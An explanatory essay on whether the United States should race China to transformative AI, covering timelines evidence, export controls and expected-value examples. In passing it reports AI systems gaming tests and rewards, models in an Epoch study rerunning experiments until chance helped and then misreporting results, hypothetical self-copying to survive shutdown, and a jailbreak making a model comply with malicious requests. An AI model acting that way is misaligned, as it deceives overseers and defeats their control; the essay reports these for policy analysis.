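# Planning for transformative AI within a few years: should the United States race China or avoid a close race?

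## What a close race to transformative AI means

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The United States and China, which lead AI development, are nuclear powers and strategic rivals. Some forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years, which would leave governments little time to settle on a strategy. Others expect a much longer wait. People also disagree about whether the United States should try to get there first, and about how a close race, in which the two countries are nearly level, would affect safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI. President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins.

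### The technology and its dangers

The term transformative AI comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it by its effects, regardless of whether a machine thinks as people do. Under the paper's more detailed definition, an AI system can qualify in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then remakes civilisation. It could do, at about the same cost, the jobs that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time employment or over half of its wages. Or it could remake the world directly, for example through a drastic advance in surveillance or autonomous weapons. So a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them could count as transformative even if it did most other human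 tasks very badly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, so a single system could both draft a contract and plan a drug trial. Rendall and colleagues use a stricter standard, the most competent humans, and mention that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Because the term is loosely defined, disagreement over whether it has arrived is partly about what counts as AGI.

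Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. A system that outdid the best physicists at physics, the best generals at strategy, and the best people in most other professions would qualify. A program that could only play chess would fall well short, even if it beat everyone. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence's advantage over us might resemble ours over frogs or fieldmice.

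The US government's terminology can now cause confusion on this point. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. "Super Intelligence" in a federal memo can therefore refer to software as ordinary as a spam filter, not just to superintelligence.

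The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short if there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI does the research that improves AI. For example, a model might discover a more efficient way to train models. Its developers would use that method to train a more capable successor, which would find the next improvement sooner. Rendall and colleagues describe the same loop in hardware, with AI helping to design better chips and make more of them. They think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the loop. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which take time.

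The race depends on compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the processing done on them, that developers use to train and run AI. Because chips are physical goods that cross borders, governments can control where they go. Export controls limit sales of advanced chips, or the tools that make them, to other countries. The United States has such controls against China but has repeatedly loosened them, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions.

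Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train these systems with rewards, and a reward is only a stand-in for what the trainer wants. A coding model that earns its reward whenever a program passes the tests can learn to tamper with the tests. A deeper difficulty, which Rendall and colleagues also raise, is that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers cannot tell from the behaviour which goal the system has.

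Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape events. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach and so survive every attempt to switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, limits the term to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery, which is reasonable because a government can still act when recovery is costly. To cause a loss of control, a system would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. The February report found that AI systems showed early signs of the ability, but not yet enough of it. By the autumn, Rendall and colleagues could cite systems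 that, in pursuit of reward, knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them.

### Race, lead and closeness

A race is a contest in which finishing first is worth so much more than finishing second that speed becomes the main goal. Most technological rivalries are not races. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the AI debate, gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power, and which every developed country now has. The atomic bomb was different, because a country either had one or did not. An AI contest fits neither case neatly. It has no fixed finish line and, unlike in a footrace, the winning margin may matter. An article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, acknowledges that a bigger lead in AI may bring bigger military or economic payoffs.

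The lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability, and analysts usually give it in months. Suppose the leader must pause for three months to fix a fault in its newest system. If it led by twelve months, it would still be nine months ahead when it resumed, but if it led by only two, it would be in second place. A race is close when the lead is so small that pausing for safety could put the leader behind. The significance of a given lead depends on the pace of progress. A six-month lead ordinarily means somewhat better products, but during an intelligence explosion it might mean whole technologies that the follower lacks.

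The closeness of a race depends on both how many months apart the rivals are and how much each minds losing. Two laboratories in friendly countries might be two weeks apart and both still stop to look for a fault, because neither would much mind if the other finished first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, calls the second factor "enmity". The two-state model in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) also treats it separately from the rivals' relative positions.

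How close a rival is and how dangerous it would be to fall behind are separate questions, as the American debate over the hydrogen bomb shows. Opponents of a crash programme to build the bomb believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while advocates believed a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The political scientist Robert Jervis uses this debate in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to show how much depends on the harm a country would suffer if it were caught out. Both sides could have agreed exactly on how far along the Soviet programme was and still disagreed about whether to hurry.

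### Why states fear coming second

Such fears turn into arms programmes through what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. His example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy too, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German navy really was a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany. Rendall and colleagues fear that the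 same could happen with AI. They believe China is not yet racing to superintelligence, but could start because Americans insist that it already is.

The fear would be greatest if the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals. The United States came closest to one between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. There was serious discussion at the time of what it might do with the monopoly, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, and in theory it could have made itself an unchallengeable world government. It did not, and then the Soviet Union built a bomb too. Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the rivals of the day. One that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, according to the online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*.

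### Two ways to avoid a close race

Someone who thinks a close race is dangerous can try to widen the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote at length, recommended in June 2024 that the United States compete fiercely for "a healthy lead". It could then "cash in" part of that lead by doing extra alignment work at the critical moment. As in the twelve-month case above, the leader can stop because no rival is close.

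The rivals could instead agree to slow down, either by limiting what they build or by halting the most advanced work. If both hold back, a small gap between them matters less, because neither falls behind by taking care. Agreement can also reduce enmity, the other part of closeness. Armstrong and colleagues list trust-building, joint projects and common aims among the things that reduce it. An agreement does require verification, which is how each party checks that the others are complying.

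Pursuing both courses at once is awkward. Export controls may add months to the American lead, but the Chinese government may see them as an attempt to hold China down, and if it does, it will mind losing even more. If the leading country agrees to slow down, it gives up some of the lead it might have built.

### Two questions, four combinations

A government therefore has to decide both whether to plan for a short window and whether to race. It might plan for a short window without being sure that the forecasts are right. Every combination of the two decisions is possible, though people often talk as if the first settled the second.

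| | Race | Do not race |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a short window | Build a lead now and spend part of it on safety | Seek limits or a halt before the technology arrives |
| Do not plan for a short window | Compete for advantage in an important but gradual technology | Let AI spread as electricity did, and catch up where necessary |

Aschenbrenner thought time was short and wanted to race. Senator Bernie Sanders also speaks as though time is short, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In the same week as Giella's report, he called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

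The urge to win is harder to explain among people who expect AI to develop gradually. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* criticizes treating AI as just another technology when the subject is alignment, but as a race America must win when the subject is delay. The criticism is fair to anyone who uses both claims to dismiss safety, but the claims can be consistent. A country might expect AI to develop over decades and still want the larger share of its military and commercial benefits, much as countries compete over aircraft. People who think AI is more like electricity can reject racing on the ground that a country that falls behind will be able to copy what it missed.

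The main positions in the debate do not correspond exactly to the four boxes. Those who want to stay ahead of China think a secure American lead is the safest outcome. Trump expressed this ambition in July 2025 when he said of the AI race that "America is going to win it", as CIO Dive reported. Those who want an agreement, including Rendall and colleagues, think that racing risks defeat, war and loss of control, and that the United States should work on safety both alone and with others. Advocates of deterrence and resilience expect states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They would also make their own societies harder to damage.

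A last group denies that there is a single race to win. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, sees many losers and no winners in the present contest. The technology analyst Dan Wang prefers the phrase "winning the AI future", which for him includes electricity supply, factories and getting firms to use the technology. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks the word fits only if AI will prove a greater weapon than the nuclear bomb and if the two countries are in a struggle for survival like the Second World War, rather than a long contest like the Cold War, in which being second to get the bomb mattered much less.

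## Why plan for arrival within a few years

A government can plan for transformative AI to arrive within a few years without thinking that it probably will, just as a city can build flood defences without expecting a flood next year. The case for planning is that nobody knows when the technology will come, some measures take years to put in place, and preparing too late may do far more harm than preparing too early.

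Informed estimates of the date differ by a decade or more. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 300 publications for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, and judged that AGI might plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Governments may not get a clear warning that would justify waiting to plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions in *When AI Builds AI* that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

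Waiting to plan is riskier because public institutions move slowly. A new regulator needs a law, then a budget, then staff who understand the subject, and each step can take a year or more. Expectations about AI can change within one budget period. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has said that when the European Union negotiated its current seven-year budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. By 2025, she expected this to happen in 2026.

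If transformative AI arrives later than expected, a government that prepared early will have wasted some money and attention, but a government caught unprepared may have to decide within weeks whether to take over a laboratory or threaten a rival, with advice from people who have only just begun to study the question. This does not justify every kind of preparation, because premature investment could also be very costly, as Negele and colleagues point out.

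### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose a government can spend 1 unit to train a team of officials to understand advanced AI. If transformative AI arrives soon, the team is worth 20, because it saves the government from expensive mistakes. If it arrives late, the team is worth only 0.5, because most of its knowledge will be out of date. If the probability of early arrival is *p*, the team's expected worth is 20*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds its cost of 1 once *p* is above 0.5/19.5, or about 3%.

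Now suppose the government is also considering an expensive race policy, such as a crash national programme combined with an all-out effort to hold China back. This policy has a net gain of 10 if arrival is soon and a net loss of 4 if arrival is late, because the country would then have spent heavily and provoked a rival without benefit. The expected gain is 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 4/14, or about 29%.

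| Policy | Net result if soon | Net result if late | Worth doing if the chance of "soon" exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap preparation | +19 | −0.5 | About 3% |
| Costly race policy | +10 | −4 | About 29% |

In general, if a policy gains *G* when arrival is soon and loses *L* when it is late, it has a positive expected value when the probability of soon arrival is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a short window should therefore fund the team but decline to race. For someone at 50%, both have a positive expected value. Different measures need different levels of confidence, so it makes little sense to ask whether a government "believes in" short timelines before it does anything.

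The example depends on the assumption that racing helps if arrival is soon, which opponents of racing deny. If they are right that a race would make war or loss of control much more likely, the +10 becomes negative. Both results are then losses, and no probability of early arrival could justify the policy. A forecast can therefore make the choice more urgent without showing that racing is right.

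The example also assumes that the cheap preparation will be ready in time. A team that takes three years to assemble is no use if the technology arrives in one. If the technology arrived before the preparation was ready in half of the "soon" cases, the preparation's average worth in those cases would fall from 20 to 10 and the threshold would rise to about 5%, which is still low. But a government that became convinced it had only a year left would do better to drop its three-year projects and look for ones it could finish in time.

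### What changes with the timetable

Export controls are perhaps the clearest case of a policy whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose the controls keep China short of advanced chips for five years but also drive it to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in the third year, China will be short of chips when compute matters most. If it arrives in the fifteenth, China may be making all the chips it needs, and the United States will have lost both the sales and the leverage. Someone who expects a long wait can therefore oppose the controls while agreeing with their supporters about how dangerous China would be with the technology.

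Marsh reports in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that opinions on export controls vary even within the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes short timelines very seriously. People disagree partly about how the controls would affect diplomacy. A larger American lead might persuade China to negotiate, because China would expect to lose a race, but it might also make the United States less interested in a deal. Knowing when transformative AI will arrive would not resolve this disagreement, because it depends on which government is more reluctant to negotiate.

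Marsh argues that delay will make a treaty harder to verify, because China will make more of its own chips and there will be more compute in the world to track down. Marsh therefore wants the United States to begin planning now for a narrow deal with China, in which each country is open about its progress and lets the other check its large data centres.

The United States could do some of the groundwork without a treaty. It could start a registry of advanced chips, partly because large data centres give off so much heat that intelligence agencies should be able to find most of them. Marsh also proposes equipment that would restrict a data centre to inference (running existing models), so that nobody could use it to train new ones. Engineers would have to design the equipment and test it on small sites, and the government would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, a workforce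 it could not put together at short notice in a crisis.

Building expertise within government takes time too. Marsh thinks that in 2025 only a handful of people across the three branches of the US government understood what was going on in AI. Federal salaries are low by the industry's standards, and specialists used to independence may not want to work under managers who know little about the subject. Marsh suggests a reserve corps, secondments from universities and nonprofits, and a joint committee of Congress with the power to subpoena company leaders. If the committee began work in January 2027 and sat for two years, it would finish at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to outdo the best human AI researchers before then.

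### The evidence on timing in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates, by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later. The group then moved its forecasts later, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that it expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

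The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

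Lifland and colleagues were influenced most by a study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from August to October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

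The finding is important, but outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The measured trend also depends on which models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

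Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave a date between July and September 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report. Staff reports can mislead, and in May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its employees, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging how much AI helps them.

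Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. It published a snapshot in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Campbell (2026) covered for Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from below 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

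The rise within six months is striking, even allowing for Claude having assessed its own work. To estimate the effect on research speed, we can assume that the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now take none. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project needs 74% of the original time, so it goes about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be greater, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because people must check what it produces. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

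A test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave less reason to expect automated research soon. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a training technique that human researchers had recently invented and that two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time to come up with something comparable. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results misleadingly.

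Newer models that apparently knew the human technique from their training data still did not match it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. They conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and the models would have done far worse a year earlier. Their result is compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up a research team a good deal by writing its code and running its experiments, even if it cannot yet invent a good method by itself. The disagreement is about how long it will take AI to do that, and a single test on one technique provides little evidence either way.

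Other evidence from late 2026 is also mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If that continues, governments will have less reliable evidence when they most need it.

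Forecasters' records give some reason to take short timelines seriously. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Most forecasts, however, were too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over 18 months, superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen.

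Together, the evidence makes a probability below 3% very hard to defend, though it does not establish that the window is short. Informed people can disagree about whether the probability exceeds 29%. Those most confident of early arrival do not necessarily want to race. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to align a superhuman researcher and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In terms of the worked example, they assign a high probability to "soon" and a negative payoff to racing.

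### The sceptics

Many sceptics accept that the models are impressive but doubt that the world will change as fast as the models do. A firm that buys a capable system must still reorganise its work, tidy its data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In May 2026, Pethokoukis argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record for how long a model could work unaided would not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Negele and colleagues found in 2025 that the evidence on AI agents in offices was inconclusive, with some surveys suggesting higher productivity and others reporting almost no effect.

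Spending suggests that customers are less hesitant than this implies. Epoch AI had expected the leading laboratories' revenue growth to slow as their products matured, but it accelerated in 2026. The acceleration may be temporary, since much of it could come from coding agents becoming good enough to be useful. Even so, slow adoption is a better argument against rapid economic change than against an intelligence explosion, which would take place inside a few companies that already use AI heavily and would not depend on hospitals or insurers changing their procedures.

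Physical limits are harder to get around. Even a very clever system needs chips and electricity, and someone has to build the power stations. Robots have improved more slowly than software, and some impressive demonstrations have relied on a person controlling the robot remotely. Anthropic has described a future in which shortages of energy and chips slow progress, but The Decoder reports that the company considers this unlikely because it sees no sign of a slowdown so far. Negele and colleagues calculated that training compute had been growing about fivefold a year. They thought the rate might fall but saw no evidence of a sharp slowdown before 2030.

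If chips and power limit progress, transformative AI may take longer to arrive, but the country with more of both will have a greater advantage when it does. A physical bottleneck can therefore be a reason both to worry less about dates and to care about export controls. Slow adoption would give institutions longer to adjust and would favour the country that is better at putting ordinary AI to use.

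### Preparing without regulating yet

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes that governments build the capacity to regulate AI while avoiding heavy regulation for now. This responds to a sceptic who might still object that preparation means regulation, which would slow a useful industry because of a danger that may never appear. Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some governance, and that the capacity to govern it well takes a long time to build.

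Winter and Bullock reject two alternatives: leaving AI development to the market and imposing strict precautionary rules. Companies have some reason to avoid disasters, which are bad for business, but competition pushes them to hurry, and they do not bear all the harm from a threat to national security. Strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight, and governments would have to write them before anyone knew which dangers to guard against.

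Winter and Bullock instead recommend modest measures. AI companies would report certain information to the government, and employees could disclose serious risks without fear of retaliation. Officials would learn to test models before release and would share their findings with allies. Legal definitions would be easier to update than those written into statutes. Voluntary standards would help protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers.

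This is the cheap preparation from the worked example, and it is again attractive because people can support it whether they expect transformative AI in 2028 or 2035. However, Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even marginally would justify its cost. That is true only of measures that do improve the odds, and people disagree about whether the most costly ones do. Supporters of a crash programme to beat China and supporters of a treaty to stop such a programme would each say that their own policy passes this test.

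Capacity can also be misused. Marsh concedes that bringing more AI experts into government could lead to bad regulation or help a president gain unilateral control over the industry, but considers this a minor drawback. People who expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 may instead find radical optionality too slow. If they are right, a government that spends the next three years building capacity will finish after the important decisions have been made. The approach works best for someone who thinks transformative AI might arrive very soon but is probably several years away.

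### How short timelines reached Washington

The United States began acting on some of these beliefs before most of the evidence above existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for much higher military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

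A small network of people did much of the work. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford and then worked for the commission. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that coined the term transformative AI, funded CSET, the RAND Corporation, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the article acknowledges.

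OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls came in, and senior officials grew more concerned about AGI. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in policy circles, which were that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The first meant the government had to act at once, and the second meant it could not wait to see how China was doing and then respond. But only the third made it essential to stop China from getting AGI first. Without it, officials would still have had good reason to prepare, but much less reason to build their policy around slowing China down.

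By the end of Biden's term, the three had combined into a strategy. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. Writers outside government, including Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were making similar arguments. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies expand its AI quickly and deny rivals the chips they needed.

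Short timelines explain at most part of the policy. The controls came before ChatGPT, and fear of Chinese competition in ordinary military and commercial AI was already strong. Ideas about AGI could have reached the White House through the network of funders and former colleagues, but those connections don't establish how much the ideas influenced the decision. The ideas may have done more to turn an existing policy into a strategy than to start the policy.

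President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His administration continued to describe AI as a race, but its officials disagreed about how close AGI was. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He said this before METR's study of Anthropic, and the evidence since then has made it harder to defend the claim that the idea was proven wrong. But his remark helps explain why the policy changed, since a government that does not expect AGI soon has less reason to deny China chips and may prefer to sell American technology as widely as it can.

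## The case for staying ahead of China

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China can disagree about what the lead is for. Some want to win as fast as possible because they think the winner will decide what happens next. Others want a lead wide enough to let the United States slow down near the end and make the technology safe. The two groups can work together for years, since both want plenty of chips and good security at the laboratories, but they disagree when the leader has to choose between speed and caution. That disagreement became public in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace and President Trump refused.

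### Racing to win

The fullest argument for racing is *Situational Awareness*, the essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It starts with a forecast of AI progress, measured in tenfold increases of "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. By Aschenbrenner's reckoning, four years of such growth had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschool child (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a bright secondary-school pupil (GPT-4, in 2023). Another jump of that size could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. A company could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

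The case for racing follows from that speed. If a year of automated research could yield what used to take decades, a country one or two years behind would face weapons decades ahead of its own. Aschenbrenner compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far more advanced weapons destroyed a large Iraqi army in days and lost very few soldiers. He thought China could compete, because it builds power stations faster than the United States and could steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American companies. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, since automated police would not change sides as human soldiers sometimes do.

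Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted it to work with a close alliance of democracies. Once the alliance was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up the race. He also wanted to use part of the lead to work on alignment, so his essay contains early forms of both positions. The official proposals that followed dealt with the race and did not provide for a pause.

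In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project the military's highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of the queue for scarce supplies. The Commission did not explain in its recommendation how the government would control such a system, a problem the original Manhattan Project did not face because a bomb has no goals of its own.

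The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its more than 90 measures include lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, and the export of complete American packages of chips, models and software to allies. It also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems. The prize differs from Aschenbrenner's. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That makes it a race for customers as much as for capability, so the plan encourages American companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to guard the weights of the best models like military secrets.

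Trump's own reasoning in September 2026 was simpler. On 13 September he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (ABC13 Houston, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Trump accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things that would not happen. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to safety measures but thought that losing the lead would threaten national security.

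Many of Trump's allies considered the warnings overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Some commentators agreed with the president, including Leavy in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Trump had already reasoned this way in May, when he called off an executive order on AI hours before the signing ceremony. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reported that he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead.

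China's own record weakens that argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy research institute, points out that China largely caught up with the United States over four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations. Chinese companies must put their training data and models through extensive vetting before release. The Carnegie Endowment says these rules were far heavier than anything in Trump's order, but does not claim that they helped China. This is good evidence against the idea that any binding rule would make the United States lose its lead. It is weaker evidence against what Trump said in September, because a company that labels and vets its products can still train more capable models as fast as it likes, which a slowdown is meant to prevent.

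### What racing to win assumes

Racing to win makes sense if China will race whatever the United States does, if whoever develops transformative AI first will set the terms for everyone else, and if those terms would be worse under an authoritarian government. People who want a wide lead also accept the last claim, and Anthropic defends it in detail in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and Anthropic fears that AI could remove that limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. A government could also deploy a new military capability within weeks of its first appearing in a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the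 Chinese state could have used it on American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, adds that they take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of the thirteen top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When a US government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence of weak protection against misuse, but little evidence on whether a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence.

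How much a Chinese victory would matter depends on whether the first country to develop transformative AI would dominate, which is a separate dispute. If the United States could catch up a year later, coming second would be a temporary setback.

An example with invented numbers shows how the assumptions depend on one another. In this example, a loss of control counts as a harm of 100 and a Chinese victory as a harm of 40. If both countries race, there is a 20% chance of a loss of control. If neither loses control, the United States wins three times out of four. The expected harm from racing is then 20 from loss of control plus 8 from a Chinese victory (0.8 × 0.25 × 40), or 28 in total.

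Suppose the United States holds back. If China does the same, the chance of a loss of control falls to 5% and the expected harm is 5. If China continues alone, it is less rushed, so the chance of a loss of control is 15%, but in the other 85% of cases China wins. The expected harm is then 15 + 34 = 49. If *q* is the probability that China continues alone, holding back has an expected harm of 5 + 44*q*. This is worse than racing when *q* is above 23/44, or about 52%.

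| Harm of a Chinese victory (loss of control = 100) | Racing does less harm if the chance that China goes on alone exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 92% |
| 40 | 52% |
| 100 | 37% |

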